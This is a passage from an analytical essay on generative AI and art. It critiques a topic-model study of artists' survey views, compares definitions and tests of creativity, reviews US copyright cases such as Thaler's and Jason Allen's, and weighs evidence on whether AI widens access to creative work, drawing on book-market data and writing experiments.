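Normalised entropy also accounts for how evenly the statements are spread. It is the sum of −p log p over all 20 topics, divided by log 20, where p is the share of a theme's statements in each topic. It equals 0 if every statement is in the same topic and 1 if the statements are spread evenly over all 20.

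| Theme | Positions | Topics reached | Compression ratio | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.176 |
| Utility | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Transparency | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.163 |
| Ownership | 24 | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| Compensation | 37 | 5 | 7.4 | 0.351 |

### Problems with the measurements

The templates cause the most serious problem. The transparency theme rests on one question with three possible answers (agree, unsure and disagree), so its 252 statements are just three sentences repeated. Identical sentences have identical embeddings, so they are always placed together. The 204 artists who wanted mandatory disclosure therefore count as 204 statements in "AI as Creative Collaborator", or 16 per cent of all the statements in the study, even though the computer effectively placed a single sentence.

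The entropy figure for transparency is the survey result in another form. The sentence in favor of disclosure fell under one topic, with 81 per cent of the statements, and the other two sentences fell under another, with 19 per cent. With logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 0.70 ÷ 4.32, or 0.163. If the artists had split evenly on disclosure, the entropy would have been higher, even with the same public debate. The figure for threat is likewise a restatement of how many artists disagreed that AI is a threat.

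Even if each of the three transparency sentences had fallen in a different topic, the entropy would have been only about 0.21. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein correctly report that their figure is significantly lower than an even spread over 20 topics would produce, but with only three sentences, the test was almost certain to give that result.

The compression ratio has a different weakness. A program that sorts text by subject should group "The artist should own it" with "the artist should not own it". Even a newspaper article that fairly explained all 24 positions on ownership might well end up in a single topic. The ratio also depends on how finely positions are counted. The study's own breakdown of the compensation answers lists 11 stances, and using those instead of the 37 positions would lower the ratio from 7.4 to 2.2.

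The topic names also deserve caution. The researchers argue that artists' claims about property get redirected into a philosophical discussion, since the ownership statements fall under the topic about authenticity. The most likely explanation, however, is that short, general sentences about AI and art were grouped with the most general passages about AI and art. The most common words in the authenticity topic are "ai", "art", "artists", "image" and "human", and those in the collaborator topic are "ai", "art", "human" and "data". The copyright topics are full of more specific words, such as "software", "Midjourney" and "Allen".

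Topic names can change considerably between versions of the study. An earlier version divided a similar collection of 131 documents into 891 passages and grouped them into 22 topics. It put all the ownership statements in a topic called "Artist backlash and ethical gatekeeping", which has little to do with the philosophy of authenticity. Topics about institutions and markets made up 35.6 per cent of the debate in that version and only 4.9 per cent in the later one. Yet Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein still conclude in the later version that stories about institutions, technology and spectacle occupy most of the debate.

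An empty topic also doesn't mean that no artists were speaking. One of the 15 is called "Artist Reflections on Technology", and its most common words are "know", "art", "really" and "artists", which look like transcribed conversation. One of the search queries was "Interviews with artists about AI image generators". An interview with an artist can therefore be counted as containing no artists because its wording is unlike a questionnaire's. Zai and colleagues found the opposite error when they used software to identify speakers in their newspapers. The software classed 32.8 per cent of the voices as politicians, ten times the human coders' figure, because it counted people whom an article only mentioned.

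### What survives

Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein anticipated part of this criticism. Survey sentences might differ from newspaper prose simply because they are short. To test this, the researchers had a language model write 250 sample statements in a range of styles, including blog posts, policy reports and union statements. They used these to find 750 short sentences in the public documents that addressed the five themes. If form explained the gap, these sentences should have been spread across topics much like the artists' statements. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how differently two groups are spread across topics, fell only from 0.363 to 0.308, and the distance between the centres of the two groups on the map grew from 2.0 to 3.8.

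Length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Tone could still be a factor, because a short sentence from a newspaper sounds different from "I agree that...". The researchers write that the collaborator topic groups the artists' statements "by tone, not by claim". They mean this as a criticism of the debate, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that most of the gap comes from meaning rather than style. The artists' half of the comparison also still consists of a few sentences counted hundreds of times.

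The check with real answers is more persuasive. The researchers placed 38 replies that artists had written in their own words on the map, and 84 per cent landed in the same region as the matching template sentences. The location therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of the templates. But the sample is small, and all the replies were about compensation, the theme with the widest spread and so the easiest to match. They can't show whether artists' own words about ownership or disclosure would have landed somewhere else.

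A more promising result comes from the researchers' validation of their data. They had retrieved 150 public sentences that were supposed to be about compensation, and two language models independently judged the topic of each. Both models accepted only 27 as being about compensation, and both rejected 106. They put many of the rejected sentences under copyright, benefits to the creative economy or lost income. The debate may seldom discuss paying artists directly, which would be a serious omission, or the search may have returned poor matches. Reading the 125 documents for proposals to pay artists could show which explanation is right.

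### "Threat or tool"

The researchers argue that media coverage tends to present AI either as a threat to artists or as a useful tool. In their simplest analysis, which doesn't use the map, they cross-tabulated the 252 artists' answers to see how many fit that choice. Sixty called AI a threat and not a positive development, while 44 took the reverse view. Together they make up 41.3 per cent of the artists. The other 58.7 per cent don't fit, including 55 artists (21.8 per cent) who saw AI as both a threat and a positive development.

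The 58.7 per cent includes 89 artists who gave a neutral answer to at least one of the questions, and some of them may not have made up their minds. The 55 who agreed with both statements are better evidence of a view that the usual story leaves out. Of the artists who had used AI art models, 30 per cent agreed with both statements, compared with 11 per cent of those who had not. Using the models may make artists more ambivalent, or ambivalent artists may be more likely to try them.

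Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein draw on a 2025 master's thesis by L. S. Bøgh at Malmö University to support their claim that the media reduce the issue to threat or tool. By their account, Bøgh compared coverage of AI art in Danish news media and found that the "threat" and "tool" framings crowded out more detailed concerns about work. They also cite a study of automation coverage in which industry received 45 per cent of the attributions of responsibility, and users and civil society 7 per cent each. This is weaker support, because journalists can hold a company responsible for a problem without giving it a chance to speak.

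Online discussion appears to be broader. Banks and Li (2025), in *Wherefore Art Thou*, followed public online debates about AI art over time and found ten themes, including labor, law, ethics and how machine learning compares with human learning. Most of the themes stayed fairly stable. People discussed fair use (an exception in American copyright law) and competing interests more after legal or political events, while discussion of the more philosophical themes shifted with new technology. Laba (2025), in *Whose imagination?*, found that people discussing image generators on YouTube repeated Silicon Valley's story about democratizing art and also raised job losses and the lack of compensation for artists.

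These two studies map the topics people discuss without identifying the speakers, so they can't show whether the complaints about pay come from artists. They are evidence, though, against the claim that pay is missing from public debate. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein acknowledge that artists are often vocal on social media, which they excluded. Artists may be present in the debate as a whole but scarce in the newspaper articles and search results that reach everyone else. Counting who speaks in each article about AI art, as Zai and colleagues did for articles about AI, would test this, but none of these researchers has done it.

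### Famous artists and everyone else

Some artists are heard easily. Several of the topics without any survey statements are about artists the documents name. One is about Harold Cohen and his drawing program AARON, another is about Sougwen Chung, who draws alongside robots, and a third is about Jason Allen, who won a prize with a picture he made in Midjourney and then sought copyright in it. All three attracted attention by doing something unusual with a machine, and a painter who has only lost commissions to one would find it hard to attract as much.

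Other artists have gained attention by opposing AI companies. In 2023, a group of artists sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein also mention two coalitions that campaign over AI training. Hollywood stars launched one, the Creators Coalition on AI, in December 2025. The other is British and includes more than 40 organizations, among them the Association of Illustrators and the Publishers Association. Illustrators and publishers can agree that AI companies should pay for training data but disagree about who should get the money.

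How well any of these people represent other artists depends on the question. The 252 artists held 137 different combinations of views across the five themes. The most common was that AI is both a threat and a positive development, that developers should disclose their training data, that pictures in an artist's style should belong to that artist, and that the artist would donate work for training anyway. Only 18 artists (7 per cent) held that combination, so no spokesperson could match more than that share on all five themes. In 2023, about 81 per cent of these artists would have agreed with a film star who called for disclosure, but only about a quarter would have agreed if she asked for a share of the revenue.

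## How creativity is defined and measured

Even artists whom reporters quote may argue at a disadvantage if other people have already decided what "creative" means. Suppose a reporter asks whether a song generator is creative. If creativity is a quality of songs, the generator's company can play a few and let listeners decide, and its engineers can measure that quality and try to increase it. If creativity depends on how someone came to write a song, a recording is little evidence, and the company would have to show what its customers did. If it depends on recognition by musicians and critics, the company has to wait for their verdict.

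The definitions that artists tend to prefer also give someone authority. In his spring 2026 essay *A Medium That Thinks*, the artist and media theorist Lev Manovich observes that the art world usually recognizes people as "AI artists" only if they train or adapt their own model. That leaves out tens of millions of people who use ordinary AI products. Curators may have good reasons for this rule, but in making it they still decided who counts as an AI artist.

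### Competing definitions

Psychologists commonly define creativity as the production of something both novel and useful in its context. A recipe for gravel soup, for example, is novel but not creative, because nobody can eat the soup. The definition is practical because a judge can apply it to a finished story without knowing anything about the writer. AI companies benefit from it for the same reason, although psychologists were using it decades before anyone sold an image generator.

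Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, treated creative work as problem-solving. In his 1973 paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, he considered an architect designing a house. The brief is vague and nobody could list all the possible designs, but the architect breaks the job into smaller problems that ordinary methods can solve, and discovers further requirements along the way. Simon saw no need for a special creative faculty, so in principle a machine could do the work too.

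Simon's architect is still finding out what the problem is while solving it, so the example doesn't support the idea that the person supplies the concept and the machine does the rest, one of the preferences that *Generative AI and Creative Work* found in AI advertising. Simon had worked on creativity earlier with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. According to *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation* (2021), they associated creative problem-solving with a product that is novel and valuable, thinking that breaks with accepted ideas, long or intense effort, and a problem so vague that formulating it is part of the task. A judge could assess the first from the product alone, but the other three mostly concern how somebody arrived at it.

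Researchers who design software for artists disagree about this as well. *What Counts as 'Creative' Work?* (Hsueh, Ciolfi Felice et al., 2024) identifies four definitions of creative work behind the idea of "creativity support" in human-computer interaction: problem-solving, cognitive emergence, embodied action, and expert activity carried out with tools. The definition a designer adopts affects what they build. A designer who thinks of choreography as problem-solving might write a program that proposes sequences of steps, while one who thinks of it as embodied action would worry about dancers having to look at a screen.

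Philosophers have mostly argued about whether creativity requires intention. Many hold that only an agent who means to make something can be creative, a requirement that *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) calls the Intentional Agency Condition. On this view, a language model is capable only of "pseudo-creativity", however good its poems are. The paper argues that generative AI has made the condition harder to defend, because the programs produce novel and valuable work that neither programmers nor users intended. A less demanding requirement is that the work come from the right kind of approach. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) reports general agreement that guessing, luck and brute force don't count, so a person who knocks over some paint and gets a beautiful picture hasn't been creative.

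Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, keeps both kinds of definition, applying one to works and the other to people. Generative AI makes it common for a work to be creative without the person being creative. Cao judges the person by whether their reasons shaped the work as it developed. They must be able to form new reasons along the way, reflect on them, act on them with some effect, and reject the direction the program is taking. The test is demanding, and few outsiders could apply it because it depends on what the person was thinking. Cao offers it partly as a set of questions for creators to ask themselves.

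*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason to care about process even if only the results matter. It argues that people acquire judgment through the resistance they meet while making things, so removing that resistance may eventually leave people unable to tell which results are good. It is a position paper and doesn't test the claim.

Finally, creativity may depend on a community. Cao draws on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who located it in the interaction between a person, a body of existing work, and the people who decide what to add to that body. Artists and companies that belong to different communities can misunderstand each other even when they use the same words. In *Generative AI and creative practices*, Chow, Celis Bueno and Pereira (2026) trace differences in the meaning of four words: technology, creativity,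 skill and authorship. They describe the art world as relatively independent of economic considerations, whereas the creative industries answer to both artistic standards and the market. A games studio might praise an artist's skill because she delivers usable characters on deadline, while a curator might praise her skill for a drawing that took a year and has no practical use. When an AI company promises to "democratize skill", the studio and the curator can understand the promise differently. *Generative AI and creative practices* is an essay about vocabulary and doesn't measure how often such misunderstandings happen.

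Some evidence suggests that the common meaning of creativity is moving towards outputs. *Creativity Reconsidered* analyses a large collection of books and another of news, and finds that English-language authors and journalists have become comfortable calling generative AI creative. *AI Virtue* (2026) finds that "creative" often appears near "generate" and "generating" in its texts, and predicts hard battles over the definition. It also asks why workers and AI should not share creativity as a common ideal. These studies record a change in usage but do not show whether journalists took it from the companies or arrived at it themselves.

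### How tests and ratings work

Most creativity tests give people an open task and score the answers. In the alternative uses test, a psychologist asks what one could do with a brick and scores how many uses a person suggests and how unusual they are. In the simpler divergent association task, people name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A computer turns each noun into an embedding, averages the distances between the first seven valid nouns across all 21 possible pairs, and multiplies the result by 100. Nouns like "cat, treaty, vinegar" would score much higher than "cat, dog, hamster".

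*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared several language models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any model. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may well have closed the gap.

But a better score would be weak evidence of creativity, because a program that picked nouns from a dictionary at random would probably do well too. The test is useful for people because those who do well on it tend to do well on other measures of creativity, but that connection may not hold for a language model. The researchers also found that GPT-4 scored higher when they raised its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are. It would be odd to say that this change makes the program more creative,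 unless creativity is defined as the test score.

The other common method asks people which of two works they prefer without telling them who or what made each. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked three AI models and writers from graduate writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. A group of 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages in pairs. When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and a higher number favors AI. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts' preference reversed, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for fidelity to the author's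 style.

The experiment is strong evidence of what readers like but less clear evidence of creativity, because the task was imitation and the AI improved after training on the books of the author it was imitating. Under a "novel and useful" test, closeness to an existing author would count against a passage. The experiment also shows that a ranking can depend heavily on the set-up, since the experts put the human writers first in one condition and the AI first in the other.

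Music appears to be similar. Cao cites a 2026 paper by Chen and Collins, which found experimentally that listeners can't always tell AI-generated music from human music and that they rate the two similarly for aesthetic experience and emotional communication. This is evidence against the claim that machine-made songs are bound to sound lifeless. But someone who thinks a song expresses a person's feelings can accept these ratings and still deny that the program expressed anything.

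*Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024) lists several further measures that developers of image models use. People rate how good a picture is and how well it matches the prompt. Software estimates a picture's beauty, how varied a set of pictures is, how far they depart from an existing collection, or how closely they match a chosen style. As an alternative, the researchers, some of whom work at Google, gave three artists several weeks with image generators and had them discuss the results with three experts on the art of the Persian Gulf region.

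One artist used the programs to add protest slogans to pictures of historical carpets and ceramics. The lettering blended beautifully into the patterns but was gibberish. The experts connected this with the imitation calligraphy that Byzantine and Renaissance artists used for decoration, and so with a long history of borrowing from a culture without being able to read it. The images would probably have scored high for beauty, and an automatic check for legible text would have recorded an ordinary bug. Neither measure would have captured the meaning the experts found in the failure. But six people recruited through personal networks can't rank a hundred models, and a company that wants to know quickly whether its new version is better will go on using scores.

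### A small example

Suppose a publisher needs a cover for a novel about a lighthouse and has two pictures to consider. One person typed "lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" into an image generator and took the first result. An illustrator drew the other picture after throwing away a dozen sketches. A panel that doesn't know how the pictures were made rates each from 1 to 7 for novelty and for usefulness as a cover. Someone else then records who decided each picture's subject, viewpoint, composition, color, light and finish. The numbers in this example are invented.

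| Picture | Novelty | Usefulness | Average | Features the person decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 2 of 6 |
| Drawn | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 6 of 6 |

A panel judging the output would rate the generated picture as more creative, while a person counting the decisions made in the process would choose the drawn one. The two could disagree this way even if they agreed on every fact about both pictures.

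Averaging also gives novelty and usefulness equal weight in the output score, which is an unstated choice. If novelty counts twice, the generated picture gets (5 + 5 + 6) ÷ 3 and the drawn one gets (6 + 6 + 4) ÷ 3, which are both about 5.3. If novelty counts three times, the drawn picture wins. The person who chooses the weights can therefore change the winner without changing any ratings. The process criterion has the same weakness, since a list that included "brushwork" and "texture" would favor the illustrator even more.

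A publisher mainly wants a cover that sells, so ranking covers by reader preference makes sense for its purpose. The same ranking would be a poor way for an art school to choose students. It is a mistake to use a score designed for one purpose to answer a different question, for example by telling the art school that its students' skills are obsolete because readers preferred an AI-generated cover.

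### Choices at every scale

Ted Chiang makes the best-known case for judging art by its process, arguing that art requires choices at every scale. By his rough count, a writer makes one choice per word, so a ten-thousand-word story contains about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred. Chiang also rejects the usual division between inspiration and drudgery. He argues that a novelist's large decisions about plot and small ones about phrasing affect each other, so she can't delegate the small ones and still make art.

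Chiang considers the objection that photographers just press a button, which is why people once refused to call photography art. He answers that photographers make many choices, about where to stand, when to press the button and how to print the photograph, and that critics took time to notice them. Defenders of AI art can say that critics haven't yet noticed the choices prompters make. That may be true, but somebody has to name those choices, as people eventually did for photography.

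Conceptual art is a harder case for Chiang. Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people carried out, and said in 1967 that "the idea becomes a machine that makes the art". Manovich mentions the composer John Cage, who used random procedures, and dancers and jazz musicians who left room for improvisation. If these people were artists, art doesn't require control at every scale. However, LeWitt presented the idea as the art, while few people who generate a fantasy landscape want to be admired for their prompt rather than for details of the image, such as the clouds. Manovich also sees a difference of degree, because artists who gave up control in earlier ways could usually imagine the range of results, and an image generator varies far more at once.

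The most direct reply is that serious users don't type one prompt and stop. Chiang's own example is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to get 20 for an exhibition. Chiang accepts that this was art but suspects that OpenAI isn't trying to serve people like Miller, since few customers want a product that takes months to produce a picture. This claim is as much about the market as about art, and it has held up only in part. Some companies now sell detailed controls to professionals, though they still sell speed to everyone else.

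Selecting one output from a large set contributes much less than the size of the set suggests, even if the set took weeks to generate. Jason Allen says he entered at least 624 prompts to make his prize-winning picture in Midjourney. If each produced four images, he chose one from 2,496. That choice carries roughly as much information as 11 yes-or-no decisions, since 11 such decisions can single out one of 2,048 options. A writer who weighed just two candidates for each word of a 10,000-word story would make 10,000 such decisions.

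The calculation leaves out whatever Allen learned from one attempt to the next and put into his later prompts, which may be most of his contribution. It also counts every decision equally, though choosing the subject of a painting surely matters more than choosing between two nearly identical greens.

Whether attempts build on each other matters more than how many there are. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *Material for Thought*, compare a generative model to clay on a potter's wheel. In their account, the user shapes the material, observes what it does, stirs it up when it becomes predictable, and selects what to keep. They built a writing program called Loom in which users direct simulated characters in this way. Someone who works like this could pass Cao's test. Cao stresses that a person who enters many prompts and picks the best result might still fail it by staying within the possibilities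 the program supplied.

Whether such control can keep improving is disputed. Manovich thinks the lack of precise control is permanent, because these models predict from patterns and must fill in whatever the user leaves open. That seems right for a single prompt, but it is less convincing for programs that let a user change one part of a picture and keep the rest, because the user's decisions can accumulate until the program has decided little on its own. If Chiang's standard is choices, it does not rule out a picture made this way. Advertisements rarely mention this method because it takes a long time.

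### Copyright as an official definition

Copyright law also depends on what counts as creating something, because it protects only what an author created. The definition determines who can stop others from copying a picture, so it directly affects who controls the picture and who earns money from it. Whether developers may train models on protected works is a separate question.

The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), concluded that people can use AI as an aid without losing copyright, and that they own whatever they themselves expressed in a work. But it found that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone did not give users enough control over the result to count as its authors. The Office describes prompts as "instructions that convey unprotectible ideas", a passage the lawyer Barry Sookman quotes in *Understanding the copyrightability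 of AI* (2025). Copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself.

The Office tested this with a prompt for a cat. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* reports that the program filled in the breed, coloring, pose and expression and added an out-of-place human hand. The Alliance represents rights holders and welcomes protection for human work, but its description is plausible to anyone who has used an early image generator.

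Two court cases test different parts of this position. In the first, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for copyright in a picture and named his system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused. In 2025 a federal appeals court agreed, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The Court's decision leaves the ruling in place, but it could still take up the question later, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

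Thaler wanted the machine to be the author, so his case decided only whether a machine can be one, although people often take it to mean that nobody can own AI art. Allen's lawsuit is closer to what most users do, because he says that he is the author and Midjourney was his tool. He edited the generated picture in Photoshop, enlarged it with other software, and tried to register the whole thing. The Copyright Office was willing to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to the part that Midjourney produced, but he declined and sued.

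In January 2026 government lawyers argued against him in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). They compare him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The painter is still the author, even if the collector has excellent taste. Copyright doesn't reward the effort of writing 624 prompts, and the lawyers argue that needing hundreds of attempts shows how little control he had. In examples they cite from the record, a request for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers, and a request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears and one with an ear missing. They also cite Midjourney's own instructions, which warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

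Allen also argues from photography, since in 1884 the Supreme Court upheld Napoleon Sarony's copyright in a photograph even though a machine had made the image. The government answers that Sarony gave the picture its visible form by arranging the pose, costume and light, and that Allen's prompts did not do this for his image. Allen points out that accidents have long been part of art. The government's lawyers reply that randomness does not in itself rule out copyright, but that here it shows how much of the picture came from the program. They could not examine the wording of his prompts because Allen would not disclose it, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

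The Office's test is more like Chiang's than like any creativity score. Artistic merit is not part of the test, so Allen's prize doesn't help him. If he had painted the same picture by hand, he could have registered all of it. Because ownership depends on how a picture was made, two identical pictures can have different owners, or one can be mostly unowned.

But the official definition also depends on what the technology can do. The lawyers say in a footnote that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Nothing suggested that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one, and each time he could only accept the whole image or try again. That argument would be much weaker for an editing model. The Office has also registered thousands of works made partly with AI, up from hundreds in January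 2025, so the rule excludes less than people often think.

Allen's case was still undecided when Romano Law described it in July in *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no ruling seems to have followed by early December. For now, a machine can't be an author in the United States, a person who only writes prompts probably isn't one, and a person who edits or arranges the results owns those contributions. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that India's copyright office has also refused to accept an AI system as an author but said that AI-generated work can have copyright.

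### Outputs without an owner

Generative AI companies have mixed interests in a definition of creativity broad enough to extend copyright to everything their programs produce. A company that sells subscriptions to an image generator gets its fee whether or not anyone owns the pictures. Its business customers care more about ownership, because a cover is worth less to a publisher that can't stop a rival from using it. Some may pay an illustrator to rework a picture enough that they can own part of the result, which would give illustrators a little work that exists only because copyright doesn't cover the unaltered picture.

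Owners of existing catalogues have commercial reasons to favor a narrow definition of creativity. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Universal Music Group told the Copyright Office that text prompts "cannot fully define an actual piece of music". That may be true, but it also suits a company whose recordings compete with songs that anyone can generate. A label that released its own generated songs would have reason to argue the opposite.

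AI developers are also software companies, and software depends on copyright. In *AI has no copyright?*, Andres Guadamuz (2026) notes that Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI put his company's figure at roughly 80 per cent. If generated work had no copyright, anyone could freely copy much of these companies' newest code. Guadamuz doubts that the law is so simple and points out that the famous refusals to recognise copyright in generated work are all American.

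Anthropic ran into the problem in March 2026, when it accidentally published part of the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The company confirmed the leak, which Fortune (2026) put at around 500,000 lines. Copies spread, and Heise's *Claude Code Leak* counted 8,100 takedown requests under American copyright law. Yet Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, had said that Claude products were "being entirely written by Claude". *Will Anthropic stop boasting its 100% vibe coded computer programs* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes his remark alongside the Office's view of prompts.

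The two positions may be compatible. Engineers who choose, arrange and correct what a model writes can own their contributions, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the leaked code they changed. Still, Anthropic would have to emphasize the engineers' part in court after playing it down in public. A software company can also keep its code secret and license it by contract, so it would still have some protection without copyright. Musicians and illustrators have to publish their work to make a living from it, so they can't rely on secrecy in the same way.

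## Does generative AI open creative work to more people?

People can make things with generative AI even though much of the output may belong to nobody. The claim that this democratises creative work has four parts: more people make things, what they make is better, the range of work grows, and newcomers find an audience. One can be true without the others. For example, a program could help a million people write novels that are all alike and that nobody reads.

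### The case for the claim

Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, start from the premise that the creative industries were already closed to many people. They report that young people in Britain from working-class backgrounds are four times less likely than better-off ones to find creative jobs, and that about 43 per cent of top-selling musicians went to private schools, compared with 7 per cent of the public. In one survey, two-thirds of creative professionals said unpaid internships were still common in their field, which favors people whose parents can pay their rent in London.

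Woodbridge and O'Hare argue that generative AI removes another barrier, the cost of technical execution. A film-maker with no budget can generate a crowd scene, and a songwriter can hear her melody with a full band behind it. They expect teams of two to five people to make feature films and large games. They also expect the technology to help disabled people who face physical barriers in an ordinary studio, and artists in poorer countries.

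According to Guadamuz (2026), in *The future of the creative industries and AI*, one person can now use AI to quickly assemble the art, voices, music and code for a game, which recently required a mid-sized team and serious funding. Film is further behind. Guadamuz mentions one feature-length AI film, which took a lot of time and effort. AI can also save a studio money without making such films affordable for beginners. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite estimates that it could cut $30 to $40 million from the cost of a $200 million film, which would still leave a budget of at least $160 million.

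Techno-positivists make a good point about creative work that never had a budget. A teacher who illustrates a lesson or a family that generates a birthday song would not have hired anyone, so without AI there would have been no picture or song.

Woodbridge and O'Hare's most provocative argument is that established artists resist AI largely to protect their privileges. They compare this resistance to the British Musicians' Union's attempt to ban synthesizers from studios and live television, and to Hollywood's disdain for digital cameras. But session players who feared losing work were hardly an elite, and people defending their own position can still be right about the harm. Woodbridge and O'Hare introduce the argument more cautiously, writing that most union and artist opposition expresses legitimate interests and that "both things are true at once". A survey comparing the views of privately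 educated and working-class artists would be a fair test of the argument.

The history they cite also poses a problem for their argument. People from working-class backgrounds made up 16.4 per cent of creative workers born in the 1950s and 1960s, but only 7.9 per cent of those born in the 1990s, who grew up with home studios and digital cameras. Part of the fall may reflect a shrinking working class. Still, cheaper equipment evidently didn't reverse it, perhaps because equipment was never the main obstacle. People also need rent money and introductions to producers, which an image generator doesn't provide. Elsewhere in the same book, Woodbridge and O'Hare warn that AI is taking over the junior tasks through which people used to learn the trade. If so, those who can't afford to learn it unpaid will lose the most.

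### Access and control

Critics such as Rehak reply that leasing access to a model is not the same as controlling it. Cao points out that subscription fees, usage quotas and platform rules limit what people can do with a model, and that people who lose access may also lose the ability it gave them. Someone who has learned to draw can still draw after canceling a subscription. Cao therefore separates the power to produce more from forming one's own judgments, deciding where AI enters the work, and getting a share of the value.

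These limits matter little to the family with the birthday song, but a two-person studio that spends three years building a game around one company's model depends on that company's prices and rules the whole time.

### More books, and somewhat more authors

The best evidence on entry comes from books. For *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel collected data on Amazon e-books, including a sample of more than 333,000 released between 2020 and 2025. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary by the study's publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts monthly releases at 80,000 to 100,000 in 2020 and early 2021, about 120,000 in late 2022, and about 300,000 by late 2025.

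The timing suggests that AI caused most of the increase, and a revised version of the study supports this more directly. Reimers and Waldfogel ran AI-detection software on over 50,000 randomly chosen titles. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) reports that they found almost no AI text through 2022, but detected it in 30 per cent of new books in 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and over 60 per cent during 2025.

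The number of writers has grown less than the number of books, because some writers now publish much faster. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), by Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, draws on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels. It identifies 385 author names that kept releasing books with substantial AI text after the first one, 287 of which began publishing faster. The most productive quarter released about 60 per cent of the later books. The paper also cites a romance author who reportedly published more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names, and who would appear as 21 new authors in a count of names. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the growth in releases to both new authors and faster work by existing ones. AI has therefore brought in new authors, but fewer than the tripling of releases suggests.

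### Is the work better?

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, provided the first widely cited evidence on quality. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

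Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, meaning how well a story suited its audience and how well it might do as a published book. The benefit went mostly to writers who had done poorly on the divergent association task, which asks for unrelated nouns. Their novelty scores rose by 10.7 per cent, which brought them level with the strongest writers, who gained almost nothing. This result matches the democratisation claim, though the stories were only eight sentences long, far shorter than a novel.

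Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.27 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than roughly 61 per cent of those working alone. The advantage is small, and many of the studies used models that are now several generations old.

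In the book market, average quality appears to have fallen. Reimers and Waldfogel measure quality by how many people rate a book, adjusted for how long it has been on sale, which is closer to a measure of readership. Books with AI text have fewer readers and lower star ratings. But they find that most of the difference is due to who uses AI, since authors who were already selling poorly are much more likely to use it. The gap is also shrinking.

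The number of good books can rise even as average quality falls. Suppose 2,000 books come out in a month instead of 1,000, with the same mix of good and bad. The 200th best is now as good as the 100th best was before, so readers have twice as many books of that standard. If the mix also gets worse, the two effects work against each other. In the January version of their study, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the top 100 releases per category and month were no better than before, but the next thousand were. They estimated that AI could eventually raise the benefit readers get from the book market by a quarter to a half. In the revision, they put the gain from AI books in 2025 at 7 per cent, which is a better guide to what readers have gained so far than the long-run projection.

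### Measuring variety

Each book can improve while the collection gets duller. To detect this, researchers need a measure of the whole collection, and a common one is the average distance between pairs of works. Software scores how similar two works are, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The variety of the collection is then

D = the average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs.

Suppose three people write stories alone, and the three pairs of stories have similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The distances are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so D = 0.7. With help from the same AI program, they write stories with similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and D falls to 0.4. Readers might rate all three new stories higher than the old ones, but someone who read only one of them wouldn't notice that the stories had become more alike.

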